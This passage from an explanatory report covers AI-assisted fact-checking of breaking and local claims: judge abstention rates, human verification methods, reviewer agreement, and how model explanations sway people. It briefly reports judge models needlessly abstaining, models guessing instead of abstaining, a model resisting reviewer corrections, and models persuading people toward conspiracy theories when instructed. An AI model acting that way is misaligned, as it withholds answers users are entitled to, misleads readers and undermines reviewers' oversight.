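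Validation rules are still useful, since readers can't check a verdict that has no identifiable source. But the rules' errors look like excessive caution by the judge unless the operator records the verdict before and after validation. That record could also shorten reviews. A reviewer who receives an overturned verdict with the relevant passage may need only a few minutes, while a claim with no evidence may require several phone calls.

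The researchers then gave the same passages to ten judge models. All ten abstained on some of the 215 claims that annotators had marked as supported or refuted. Counting verdicts that the rules overturned, the judges left between 17 and 82 claims open (8% to 38%). Larger models did not consistently leave fewer open. The three Qwen models, with 9, 27 and 122 billion parameters, left 17, 37 and 28 claims open. The researchers did not check whether the passages in this test were sufficient, so some abstentions may have been justified. At least seven judges left the same 26 claims open, possibly because the evidence for those claims was thin.

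Such differences can greatly affect how long a check takes. Suppose five claims an hour have enough evidence for a verdict. A system that needlessly abstains on 8% of them sends a reviewer 0.4 claims an hour, while one that abstains on 38% sends 1.9. If the reviewer can finish two an hour and has no other work, the average time to a finished check is about 38 minutes in the first case and ten hours in the second.

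To find needless abstentions, an operator can have the model record its best guess even when it abstains. *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (2024) uses measures based on this idea, including the share of abstentions in which the model would have been wrong and the share of potential wrong answers that abstaining prevented. These measures need care with breaking claims. If, before any evidence exists, the model correctly guesses that a bridge has collapsed but abstains, they count the abstention as a mistake even though it was the right decision.

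### Why other audits blame retrieval

The judge had complete evidence in 56 of 62 errors, but the small collections contained little except the right evidence, so retrieval could hardly fail. In audits on the open web, retrieval accounts for more of the errors. In the six-chatbot audit of BBC stories, for example, most errors came from failing to find the right source.

When Pavlíček and colleagues used the full collections, errors on claims with reference evidence rose from 62 to 90, and their causes changed.

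| What happened to the reference evidence | Errors with small collections | Errors with full collections |
|---|---|---|
| It was not in the collection | 0 | 37 |
| It was in the collection, but the search missed it | 0 | 28 |
| The system found it but dropped some when selecting passages | 2 | 3 |
| All of it reached the judge | 56 | 20 |
| Technical failure | 4 | 2 |

The share of errors made with all the evidence available fell from 90% to 22%. The open web is probably more like the full collections, especially for a local claim whose best source may not be online. The two kinds of study are therefore compatible, since most of the errors that remain once retrieval works are in reading and validation.

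The figures in the last column are approximate. For the real-world claims, the researchers counted the evidence as complete if the judge received at least one passage from every cited page, even an irrelevant one. Conversely, the judge may sometimes have had enough evidence from a page that the annotators did not cite.

More automated searching did not clearly help. An agent that chose its own searches made 8 to 11 model calls per claim with the full collections, versus about one for a single search. It was more accurate on two test sets and less accurate on the third, but none of the differences was statistically clear. On 714 further Wikipedia claims, it scored 1.5 points lower than the single search, which could also be due to chance. These tests used one small model and fixed collections, so a stronger model on the open web might gain more. Still, when a search finds nothing about a local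 claim, handing it to someone who can phone the council is probably better than continuing to search automatically.

### How often current models guess

Handing over is easier if a model recognises when it doesn't know the answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures this with a set of difficult factual questions. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, explain that the models have no search tools and are told to answer only if they are confident. The guessing rate, which the company calls the "hallucination rate", is

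guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + abstentions)

so questions that the model answers correctly do not count.

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). In October, it had reported 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the questions that month, so these rates are not directly comparable with older ones, such as the 81% that Jackson and colleagues reported for GPT-5.

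Models guess often, perhaps partly because most tests reward guessing. If a wrong answer scores no worse than an abstention, guessing can only improve the score.

These rates measure memory of mostly established facts. In the original test, fewer than 2% of the questions concerned facts that first became available in 2025. A model that seldom guesses from memory might still rely on a false early report it finds through search, so operators also need to test abstention with search switched on.

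The results do show why the most knowledgeable model is not always the best for a system with reviewers. Artificial Analysis also publishes an index equal to the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The table below combines this index with the guessing rates to give approximate results for every 100 questions. The last column applies the handover rule's invented costs of 2,000 for each wrong answer and 160 for each question handed over, and treats the few partly correct answers as abstentions.

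| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not answered | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 12,100 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 15,200 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 37,400 |

Argon has the lowest cost even though it answers the fewest questions correctly. If a wrong answer cost only 300, Carbon would be cheapest, and at 100, Opus would be. These totals assume that reviewers can handle the extra work. Argon would send them about three times as many questions as Opus would, which could cause long delays in a queue that is already nearly full.

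## How a reviewer checks a fresh or local claim

A reviewer who takes over a claim needs evidence the software lacked. The Norwegian organisation Faktisk has documented how it finds it. Six media companies founded Faktisk in 2017, and it has only 15 employees, according to Digital Watch's *Lightning Talk #118 Building Resilience How We Fight Disinformation* (2025). In 2022 it set up Faktisk Verifiserbar, a team of reporters from newsrooms across Norway, to check pictures and videos of the war in Ukraine. Requests come from the parent companies and through a public email tip line.

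*Online Multimedia Verification with Computational Tools and OSINT* (Khan, Furuly and colleagues, 2023) describes the team's methods and 81 of its cases. Faktisk staff helped write the paper and it gives no error rate, so it is better evidence of how the team works than of how often the team is right.

### The steps and who does them

The team asks whether an item is original, who made it, and where, when and why. The table adapts these questions to fresh and local claims in general and suggests how to divide the work.

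| Step | Software does well | Software should only suggest | A person has to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restate the claim | Record the post and its time | Which place and event it means | Ask the sender what is unclear |
| 2. Trace the first source | Find earlier copies | Which copy is the original | Question whoever made it |
| 3. Separate reports from copies | Group matching texts and images | Who relied on whom | Find out how each source knows |
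| 4. Locate and date images | Extract frames, look up weather and sun position | Likely places and times | Match landmarks and rule out alternatives |
| 5. Contact someone | Find numbers, translate questions | Whom to ask | Judge the answer |
| 6. Decide, label or wait | Assemble the evidence | A verdict and its wording | Approve it |
| 7. Look again | Repeat searches on schedule | Whether new evidence matters | Revise the verdict |

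A reviewer might restate "the bridge at Millford has collapsed" as "part or all of the road bridge at Millford fell before 8:10 this morning". The restatement makes it clear what evidence would refute the claim, such as a photograph of the whole bridge standing at 8:30. Faktisk's log also has separate fields for when an event happened and when someone posted the item.

The second step can end a check early. In August 2022, a video spread of a crying soldier who was supposedly a Russian under fire in Kherson. Faktisk used a face-search tool and reverse image search, which looks for other copies of a picture, and found that a Kazakh television channel had published the same video in 2019.

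Image search works less well for new images. Khan and colleagues say that search engines typically find the right images only two days after an event. A search that finds nothing on the first day is therefore little evidence that a picture is new.

Copies can also make a claim look better supported than it is. Suppose the odds that Millford's bridge has fallen start at 1 to 20, and residents are four times as likely to report a collapse that happened as one that didn't. Reports from three people who each looked at the bridge independently multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, raising the probability to about 76%. If all three are instead forwarding one neighbour's post, their reports multiply the odds by at most 4, and the probability is at most about 17%.

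Reviewers need to check a claim even when the person sharing it is an expert. A retired lieutenant general who often comments on the war in Norwegian media shared a picture of a Ukrainian soldier with a swastika that Russians had supposedly carved into his back. Faktisk found the same picture in older, unrelated posts.

### Locating and dating an image

To find where in Donetsk a video of an artillery shell on a road was filmed, Faktisk's reporters went through it frame by frame and found a car wash sign. They translated the sign, searched a map for car washes in the city and compared the video with street-level photographs of them from 2011 until a house front, a pole and a fence matched.

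Newer tools help reviewers find candidate locations faster. SPOT, from the German broadcaster DW, searches for places that match a description in ordinary language. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI is already helping fact-checkers* reports that Faktisk has used GeoSpy, which compares features of a photograph with those of regions, countries and cities. If a claim is about one bridge, the reviewer still has to identify the bridge after a tool finds the right city.

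Faktisk also helped develop a tool to identify military vehicles. It lists the five most likely types, according to IRCAI's *Tank Classifier*, an entry in a directory of AI projects. The list encourages a reviewer to compare the candidates rather than accept a single answer.

Reviewers usually work out where a video was filmed before they work out when, because weather and sunlight depend on the place. In May 2022 Faktisk received a video of Russian missile vehicles supposedly heading for the Finnish border in response to Finland's plan to join NATO. Road signs placed the convoy 127 km from the border. Satellite images showed snow there as late as 23 April, but the video showed none. A car's wipers were on in the video, so the team looked for rainy days. The evidence pointed to May, the month Finland began the process of joining, but the team could not confirm the exact day, and the evidence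 can't show why the vehicles were moving.

Shadows can give a time of day. If a post of height h casts a shadow of length s on level ground, the sun's elevation θ satisfies

tan θ = h/s

A two-metre post casts a three-metre shadow when the sun is about 34° above the horizon. On most days when the sun climbs higher than that, it passes 34° once in the morning and once in the afternoon, so the reviewer also needs the date and the shadow's direction.

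A reviewer can check how far a camera was from an explosion by timing the delay between the flash and the bang, which is about nine seconds at 3 km. In December 2022, two security cameras recorded an explosion near Engels airbase in Russia. Faktisk matched the camera positions to street-level photographs and used the speed of sound to check that the cameras were near the base. Satellite images showed a bomber apparently undamaged the day before the explosion and surrounded by firefighting foam the day after. Together, the evidence established that there was an explosion at the base and that it may have damaged an aircraft.

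### Contacting someone and deciding

Journalists should ask eyewitnesses where they stood, what they saw and what device they used. Khan and colleagues report that people often admit, when asked directly, that they did not film the footage. Journalists can also ask for the original file, because social media platforms usually strip the metadata (the embedded record of time, device and sometimes location) from uploads. People can edit metadata, so it also helps to compare the footage with other pictures from the same spot.

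A reviewer also needs to ask officials precise questions. For a rumour about a bridge, "Is the bridge standing, is it open, and when did someone last look?" is better than "Is the rumour true?", because an official might answer the second question from a road-closure page that nobody has updated.

Faktisk classifies a finished case as verified, partially verified, not verifiable, false or misleading. A separate field shows whether the work is complete, in progress or on hold. Without that field, "not verifiable" on a breaking claim could mean either that no evidence will ever exist or that the reviewer is still waiting for it, for example until a council office opens. A second person must approve the written report before the team publishes it to a media archive that Norwegian journalists can use.

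The team finished 59 of the 81 cases within a day. A Faktisk adviser told the Reuters Institute that a credible check takes between half an hour and three days.

A reviewer should schedule another check for when new evidence is likely to arrive. At Engels, the useful satellite image came a day after the explosion. For a new photograph, it makes sense to repeat the image search after two days, even if the verdict already looks settled.

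### What fact-checkers need from their tools

Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025), in *Show Me the Work*, interviewed ten fact-checkers and investigative journalists from five continents in mid-2024. Most of them cared little how a tool picked out claims to check, since a mistake there costs little. When a tool supplied evidence or a verdict, they wanted its explanation to show:

- what it searched for, which sources it checked and why it chose them
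- the exact passage, frame or moment behind its conclusion
- the reasons for any uncertainty
- what information was missing
- enough detail for someone else to repeat the check

Tools often gave only a confidence percentage. "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" asked one participant. Another said a bare score would make them more sceptical, but it would help to know that the tool was unsure because a report's author had often had papers retracted. Software can still use a score to decide when to pass a claim to a reviewer, but the reviewer needs to know what to investigate.

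For the Millford claim, a useful handover note might read: "The county's road page, last updated at 6:00, and the local radio site don't mention the bridge. The photograph matches an older one from another country. We still need an account from someone who has seen the bridge since 8:10." The reviewer can see from the last sentence that the next step is to find a witness.

The participants also wanted primary sources, such as court documents, raw data or the person who made the claim, while automated systems tend to rely on news articles and Wikipedia. Language was another problem. A Nigerian journalist said that most AI tools could not understand African accents, though an Argentine fact-checker praised a locally made transcription tool. The Reuters Institute found similar limits in Georgia, where software could match posts that named a politician or news outlet but not posts on the same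 theme.

Some participants avoided paid tools because readers could not use them to repeat the check. GeoSpy's Pro version raises the same problem, since in January 2025 it was open only to police, government agencies, investigators, journalists and business customers, according to The Star's *This AI tool claims to be able to geolocate any photo* (2025). A reviewer can use the tool to find a place and then publish a comparison with public maps, which readers can check themselves.

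They disagreed about how closely an explanation should follow the model's workings. Some preferred a simple account that they could show readers. One feared that the tool might invent the method it described, which seems a serious risk if the explanation is meant to let others repeat the check.

Ten interviews are too few to show how common these views are, and the tools have changed since 2024. The need to see the source and know what evidence is missing is less likely to go out of date.

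### Correcting the model's reasoning

A reviewer who spots a mistake in a draft can point it out to the model in a chat, but the model may ignore part of the correction or lose track of the claim. Sahnan, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *CO-FACTCHECKER*, propose editing the model's reasoning instead. In their system, released in April 2026, a model writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and the reviewer comments on this reasoning in ordinary language. A second, smaller model then removes or rewrites the faulty steps and adds any general guidance, and the first model continues from the edited version.

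Suppose the draft's reasoning includes the statement that a photograph shows Millford's bridge in the river. If the reviewer corrects this in a chat, both the statement and the correction remain in the model's input. Co-FactChecker can delete the statement instead.

Sahnan and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for editing. Let L* be the lowest expected loss the model can reach once the faulty step is gone, and β the extra loss from leaving it in. Then

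expected loss after chat ≥ L* + β

Nothing the reviewer adds in a chat removes the faulty step, so the extra loss remains. But the proof assumes β is above zero and doesn't show how large it is. It also compares chat with the best possible edit, while a real editor can misunderstand the reviewer.

The researchers tested the system on 987 claims from a dataset called ExClaim and 172 claims from the fact-checking site Snopes that were neither fully true nor fully false. A language model played the reviewer for up to three rounds. In the table, F1 measures the verdict labels, and the reasoning score measures how well the model's reasoning agrees with and covers the published fact-check.

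| Method | F1, ExClaim | F1, Snopes | Reasoning, ExClaim | Reasoning, Snopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Correction by chat | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Co-FactChecker | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.33 |

A real reviewer of a breaking claim has no published fact-check to read. The simulated reviewer had one, so the test measures how well a model uses correct advice.

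The advantage in F1 over chat is also uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.04 to 0.12 on ExClaim and from −0.001 to 0.14 on the Snopes claims. On the Snopes claims, the advantage shrank from 8 points with a 14-billion-parameter model to 4 with a 32-billion-parameter model and 2 with a 70-billion-parameter model. Stronger models may need this kind of editing less.

The lead in reasoning is larger, but more than half of it comes from chat spreading the reasoning over several replies. When the researchers combined and summarised those replies, the chat scores rose to 0.32 and 0.29.

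Two professional fact-checkers and three researchers then tried both methods on 14 claims. Overall, they preferred Co-FactChecker and found it took less effort. They rated the practical usefulness of working with the model at 3.3 out of 5. One participant said the editor had misread a comment and led the reasoning in a wrong direction that was hard to correct. An operator should therefore show each proposed edit before applying it and keep the original text so that a reviewer can undo the edit.

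Another weakness, which matters more for fresh and local claims, is that with either method the model often treated thin evidence as sufficient, guessed at missing details and resisted the reviewer's guidance. The system also didn't search again when the reviewer commented. A reviewer who has just spoken to the county official could tell the model what the official said, but the model might not accept it. It is quicker in that case for the reviewer to write the verdict.

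### Wording a provisional verdict

At 8:40, with no answer from the county, the Millford reviewer could publish this:

> **Not yet verified as of 8:40, Tuesday 3 March.** We do not know whether the road bridge at Millford has collapsed. The photograph in the post shows a bridge in another country. We have not reached anyone who has seen the Millford bridge since 8:10. We have asked the county and will update this page by 9:15. A photograph taken at the bridge this morning or a statement from the county could change this verdict.

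"We do not know" is safer here than "there is no evidence", which readers might take as a denial. The reviewer also assesses the photograph separately from the claim, because a false picture can circulate even when the collapse is real. The reviewer then names the evidence that would change the verdict, so people near the bridge know what to send.

The reviewer should post an update at the promised time even if nothing has changed. If the county still hasn't answered at 9:15, the reviewer should note that on the page and give a new time. When the county's answer changes the verdict to "refuted", the reviewer should keep the 8:40 wording below the new wording. This is an update because the first version was accurate when published. If the reviewer had written in that version that the bridge was open, the page would need a correction admitting the mistake.

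Fact-checkers disagree about whether to publish when they can't find the evidence. Three of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed had abandoned claims for lack of information. Another argued that "the lack of information is also information", because it can show that a popular belief has no good basis. Publishing seems better when a claim is already affecting people's decisions, because otherwise they have only the rumour.

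### Reaching people who saw the first version

An updated web page reaches only the people who return to it. A tip line can reach more people if it keeps a list of everyone who asked about a claim and sends them each new version. When Faktisk publishes a report, it emails whoever requested the check, and it alerts a list of media staff if the event is newsworthy. It could send later corrections to the same addresses.

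In March 2020, Facebook put warnings on about 40 million posts about COVID-19 based on around 4,000 fact-checking articles (Rosen, 2020, *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation*). Software found copies of each false story, so each article led to warnings on an average of 10,000 posts. A mistake in an article can spread just as widely, so the platform needs a record of which posts carry a label based on that article in order to correct them all.

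In April 2020 Facebook also announced messages for people who had liked, commented on or reacted to harmful COVID-19 misinformation that it later removed. The first messages directed people to general information about false claims. In December Facebook switched to notifications that showed the post and explained why it was false. These could reach people who never looked at the post again, but not those who had only read it. Rosen gives no figures on whether the messages changed anyone's beliefs. A platform could use the same system to tell people that one of its own labels was wrong.

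### Facebook and the laboratory-origin claim

Facebook's treatment of claims about the origin of COVID-19 shows the risk of treating an open question as settled. On 8 February 2021 it added the claim that the disease was "man-made or manufactured" to the list of falsehoods it would remove. On 26 May it stopped removing the claim, citing ongoing investigations and advice from health experts. Fortune (2021) reported the reversal the next day.

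*No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (Lu and Setiawan, 2026) says that Facebook was removing such posts in April 2020. Facebook's own announcement puts the start in February 2021, as does an internal email in the House Judiciary Committee's *The Censorship-Industrial Complex* (2024). The confusion may have arisen because Facebook announced both changes as updates to a post it had first published in April 2020. Before the ban, fact-checkers could already rate posts false, which led to warnings and less distribution but not removal.

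The committee's report, a partisan document by congressional staff, argues that the Biden White House coerced Facebook, but the emails it quotes are still useful evidence. According to one, Facebook began removing the claim in response to public pressure and "tense conversations" with the new administration. In another, from July 2021, an employee wrote, "We shouldn't have done it." A message published by NCLA (2023), a US legal group, adds that Facebook had removed four claims that several fact-checkers had rated false, without an assessment of the harm they could do.

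The policy also blurred the claim that the virus was manufactured with the claim that it escaped from a laboratory. A natural virus could escape from one too, yet the email quoted by the committee describes Facebook as removing the "Wuhan lab leak theory". Restating the claim carefully at the start would have separated the two and required evidence on each.

Facebook's reversal did not show that either claim was true. In June 2025, WHO (2025) published a report by an expert group that still lacked much of the information it needed to assess every hypothesis. WHO's director-general said that both a laboratory leak and spread from animals remained possible. "Not enough evidence" would have been a sound verdict on the leak claim in February 2021, in May 2021 and four years later. If Facebook had put a dated label with that verdict on the posts instead of banning them, people could have read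 them and seen the state of the evidence at the time.

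## How reliable reviewers are, with and without machine help

Most disputed claims have no definitive answer to check a verdict against, only the conclusions of other reviewers, so researchers tend to measure how often reviewers agree. When two reviewers reach opposite verdicts on the same evidence, at least one is wrong. High agreement doesn't prove that reviewers are accurate, though, because they may have made the same mistake.

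### How often professionals agree

Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, compared the verdicts of Snopes and PolitiFact. Their software found 749 Snopes claims from January 2016 to August 2022, about 6% of Snopes's output, that PolitiFact also seemed to have checked. The two organisations gave 521 of them (69.6%) the same rating. The researchers then read the other 228 pairs to see why the ratings differed.

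| Reason for the different ratings | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Snopes has extra categories, such as "miscaptioned" | 98 |
| The articles focused on different parts of the claim | 59 |
| The claims were similar, but the key fact was different | 57 |
| The organisations checked at different times | 13 |
| The verdicts contradicted each other | 1 |

The 13 timing cases are the most relevant to breaking claims. On 9 April 2021, Snopes gave an "unproven" rating to a claim that the rapper DMX had received a COVID-19 vaccine days before his heart attack. PolitiFact rated it false three days later, citing the Snopes article. Both verdicts may have been right when published. Timing would probably explain a much larger share of disagreements in a sample of breaking claims.

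Other comparisons also suggest that professionals disagree more about degree than about basic accuracy. Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, found that PolitiFact and the Washington Post's Fact Checker agreed on obvious truths and falsehoods but much less on statements in between. An earlier abstract of the study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check* (2017), gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.52. Kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

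κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of claims on which two reviewers agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If chance alone would produce agreement on half the claims, a kappa of 0.52 means that they agreed on 76%.

Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, compared the Post's and PolitiFact's checks of Donald Trump's statements. The two agreed almost completely on whether a statement was true or false, but only moderately on how deceptive it was. An operator can therefore avoid some disputes, such as whether a claim is "false" or "mostly false", by offering reviewers only the labels "supported", "refuted" and "not enough evidence".

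Professionals agreed less in a study where they worked alone. For *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (2021), Allen, Arechar and colleagues hired three experienced freelance fact-checkers to research 207 articles, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They could label an article true, misleading, false or "can't tell". All three chose the same label for 49.3% of the articles, two of the three agreed on 42.0%, and all three differed on 8.7%. Their agreement was 0.38 on a version of kappa for more than two raters. After a trial round, the researchers discussed the disagreements with the fact-checkers and found reasoned differences of opinion rather than carelessness.

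This looks much worse than the single contradiction between Snopes and PolitiFact, but those organisations choose their own claims, have their articles edited and sometimes read each other's work, as in the DMX case. The freelancers worked independently on articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged. A reviewer who takes the next breaking claim from a queue is probably closer to the freelancers' position.

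Experts also disagree about current claims. In *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting, their agreement on whether claims were accurate was 0.39 on a scale similar to kappa. One example was the claim that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit as of 11 May 2026. Experts can reasonably differ on how many countries' statements are needed to support "most".

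Reviewers may not agree on whether there is any relevant evidence. In *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), five medical experts each judged the same five claims using the same research abstracts. All five found no relevant abstracts for three of the claims. For the other two claims, the experts found relevant abstracts in five of the ten judgements and none in the other five. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that reviewers can disagree about when to abstain as well as about the verdict.

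Published corrections also show some of the mistakes professionals make. *Beyond compliance* (2026) examines 1,555 corrections from the websites of 62 European fact-checking organisations. The count doesn't measure how often fact-checkers make mistakes, because some errors go unnoticed and an organisation with many corrections may simply be more open about them.

### Small crowds of untrained people

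Allen and colleagues also tested whether ordinary people could do the same job. In February 2020, they recruited 1,128 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person rated the accuracy of 20 of the 207 articles from the headline and opening lines alone, taking about 36 seconds per article. The researchers averaged the ratings of small groups balanced between Democrats and Republicans.

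When participants could see who had published the article, the average of eight ratings correlated at 0.58 with the professionals' average rating. This was not significantly different from the average correlation of 0.62 between pairs of professionals. With 22 ratings per article, the crowd's correlation rose to 0.66.

The comparison flatters the crowd slightly. The average of three professionals is steadier than any one of them, so it is easier to correlate with. If the three professionals' ratings varied by similar amounts, the average correlation between the crowd of 22 and a single professional would be

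0.66 × √((1 + 2 × 0.62)/3) ≈ 0.57

On this basis, the crowd did a little worse than another professional would have, which is still impressive for people who did no research.

Crowds of 26 who could see the publisher rated a randomly chosen true article higher than a randomly chosen other article 86% of the time. The figure was at least 90% for articles on which all three professionals agreed, but between 74% and 78% when they disagreed.

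Individual participants often made mistakes. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) also reports low agreement among crowdworkers on every rating scale it tested. Averaging the ratings helps because some people rate an article too high and others too low. Allen and colleagues also assigned articles at random, which makes organised voting harder than on services like X's Community Notes, where volunteers choose what to rate.

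### Crowds judging fresh news

Averaging works badly when most people make the same mistake. Suppose 25 people vote on a claim and each independently has a 60% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 85% of the time. If a convincing false report lowers each person's chance to 45%, the majority will be right only about 31% of the time, and adding more people will lower that figure further.

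Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021), in *Moderating with the Mob*, tested crowds on newly published articles. They picked 135 popular articles from low-quality news sources, some left-leaning, some right-leaning and some with no clear slant. About 90 American adults and a group of professional fact-checkers judged each article within 72 hours of publication. The public gave 12,883 ratings in total.

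The researchers took the professionals' most common verdict as correct. *A Modest Ox* (Tech Policy Press, 2021), their own account of the study, reports that crowds of randomly chosen or politically balanced participants matched that verdict less than 63% of the time under simple rules such as taking the most common answer. Crowds with high political knowledge matched it 64% of the time. A single professional matched the other professionals' most common verdict 72.8% of the time.

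Two machine learning methods reached 68% using the ratings, close to the professional benchmark of 69.4% on the same articles. But most of the methods tested did no better than the simple rules, so the best results may be partly due to luck.

The study by Godel and colleagues is a closer test for breaking claims than the earlier one by Allen and colleagues, because participants usually had to judge an article before any fact-checking organisation had covered it. Many of the articles in the earlier study were months or years old, and their accuracy was well established. But Godel and colleagues also used only low-quality sources and showed people whole articles instead of headlines. They think the choice of articles could explain much of the gap in results, so the effect of freshness alone is unclear.

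Their benchmark also provides estimates of how often professionals are wrong, assuming that each article is a yes-or-no question and that reviewers make mistakes independently. A single professional was wrong 27% of the time if the other professionals' most common verdict was always right, or about 16% of the time if that verdict was no more reliable than one person's. Both figures are far above the 3% assumed in the handover example. However, the professionals in this study used only internet research and would probably have done better if they had called sources.

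Neither study tested local claims. A crowd of strangers can judge a post about Millford's bridge only by how plausible it sounds, while one resident can check the bridge in person.

### When searching makes people less accurate

People who doubt an article are often told to search online. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, tested this advice on Americans in five experiments. They again used popular recent articles and had professional fact-checkers decide which were false or misleading. The last two columns of the table show how much searching raised the share of "true" ratings.

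| Experiment | Time since publication | Ratings of false articles | Rise for false articles (points) | Rise for true articles (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate groups | Up to 48 hours | 2,275 | 5.7 | 7.2 |
| 2. Same people before and after searching | Up to 48 hours | 2,020 | 7.1 | 2.1* |
| 3. As in 2, with the same articles but new people | 3–6 months | 1,964 | 6.6 | 4.7 |
| 4. As in 2, with COVID-19 articles | Up to 72 hours | 772 | 6.7 | 3.0* |
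| 5. Separate groups, with search results recorded | Up to 72 hours | 1,485 | 10.7 | 15 |

\* Could be due to chance.

Searching made people more likely to believe false articles in every experiment. It often helped them accept true ones too, but in the second experiment belief rose more for false articles than for true ones. Of the people who had correctly rated a false article as false or misleading, 17.6% changed their answer to "true" after searching. Only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed a false article changed to "false or misleading".

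Poor search results seem to explain much of this. A "data void" is a topic or phrase for which a search engine has little reliable material to return. Publishers of false stories often copy one another and use distinctive wording, so a search for that wording finds several pages that appear to confirm the story.

In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded what people typed into Google and the first ten results. About 38% of people searching about a false article saw at least one link to an unreliable news site, compared with 15% of those searching about a true article. When people pasted in the false article's headline or web address, the search returned an unreliable link 77% of the time, compared with 21% for other searches. These figures fell to 57% and 18% when the researchers excluded the article itself from the results.

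One false article warned that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Of the searches that included the full phrase, 63% returned an unreliable site, compared with none of those that used "famine" without "engineered".

Searching raised belief in false articles among people who got at least a tenth of their results from unreliable news sites, but not among people whose first ten results all came from very reliable ones. This fits the explanation that unreliable results caused the increase but doesn't prove it, because people who get better results may differ in other ways. For example, people with lower digital literacy were more likely to paste the headline into the search engine.

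The third experiment is perhaps the most surprising, since the effect was about as large several months later. Most false stories are never fact-checked, so a fact-check may still not be available after a wait.

Some studies found that searching helps. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated misleading videos as less credible after an internet search, with the average score for the content falling from 2.2 to 1.9. The subject may have been easier to research than many of the stories Aslett and colleagues used, although their fourth experiment was also about COVID-19. In *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (2021), people who searched for evidence or reviewed evidence supplied to them made better judgements and showed less partisan bias. The quality of that evidence probably matters more than searching.

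For the Millford claim, a reviewer should search for the bridge or road by name instead of pasting in the post. If a page repeats an unusual phrase from the post, the reviewer should suspect that both have the same source.

### How people respond to a machine's explanation

A language model can save a reviewer from reading search results, but its mistakes can be persuasive. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, divided 80 online workers into five groups of 16. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them true, from a dataset of claims written to fool readers. Some groups saw ten Wikipedia passages, an explanation by GPT-3.5, or both. Another saw two explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

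GPT-3.5's single explanation gave the right answer for 78% of the claims. The table shows how often people in each group were right, both on those claims and on the claims where the explanation was wrong.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the single explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Average time per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | not compared |
| Passages | 79% | 54% | 2.5 minutes |
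| Single explanation | 87% | 35% | 1.0 minute |
| Passages and single explanation | 87% | 43% | 2.7 minutes |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% | not compared |

Overall, people were right 74% of the time with the explanation and 73% with the passages, so the explanation seemed to save time without reducing accuracy. But when the explanation was wrong, people did worse than if they had guessed. They also spent about as long on these claims as on the others, which suggests they did not notice anything suspicious.

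These results give a rough idea of how accurate a model must be before its explanations help people more than the passages do. If the model gets a share a of claims right, people's expected accuracy is 0.87a + 0.35(1 − a) with the explanation and 0.79a + 0.54(1 − a) with the passages. The two are equal when a is about 0.70. If the model is right on 60% of fresh claims, people would be right about 66% of the time with its explanations and 69% with the passages. The threshold is uncertain because the groups were small and the calculation assumes that people would respond the same way to a different mix of claims.

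GPT-3.5 is now very old, and current models are right far more often, but their mistakes could be harder to spot. When people in the study resisted a wrong explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself (41% of cases). More coherent explanations would contain fewer such clues.

Advice can also fail to help when it is mostly right. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) describes a randomised experiment with political headlines in which the model identified 90% of the false ones. Its advice did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false, whereas fact-checks written by people did. The model's advice lowered belief in true headlines that it had wrongly labelled false, and raised belief in false headlines when it was unsure. Operators should test whether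 their "not yet verified" labels also raise belief in false claims, since readers might take an expression of doubt as partial support.

More recent models can persuade people to believe or doubt a conspiracy theory. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a model about a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about. They told the model to argue either for or against the theory. Both kinds of conversation changed average belief substantially, and people rated the model that argued for the conspiracy as more informative. Arguments against the theories produced more of the large changes in belief, and a later correction could reverse the effect of arguments for them. The models were following instructions to persuade, so the study doesn't show how often an honest model would mislead a reviewer,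 but it does suggest that an explanation's persuasiveness is a poor guide to its truth.

Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. For *NewsBench*, a senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 cases in which an AI judge had flagged a claim as false but experts had marked it true. In 60% of them, the AI was right or the claim was meaningfully ambiguous. One claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. An operator could send such disagreements to a second person instead of always siding with the first reviewer.

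### When a person and a machine do better together

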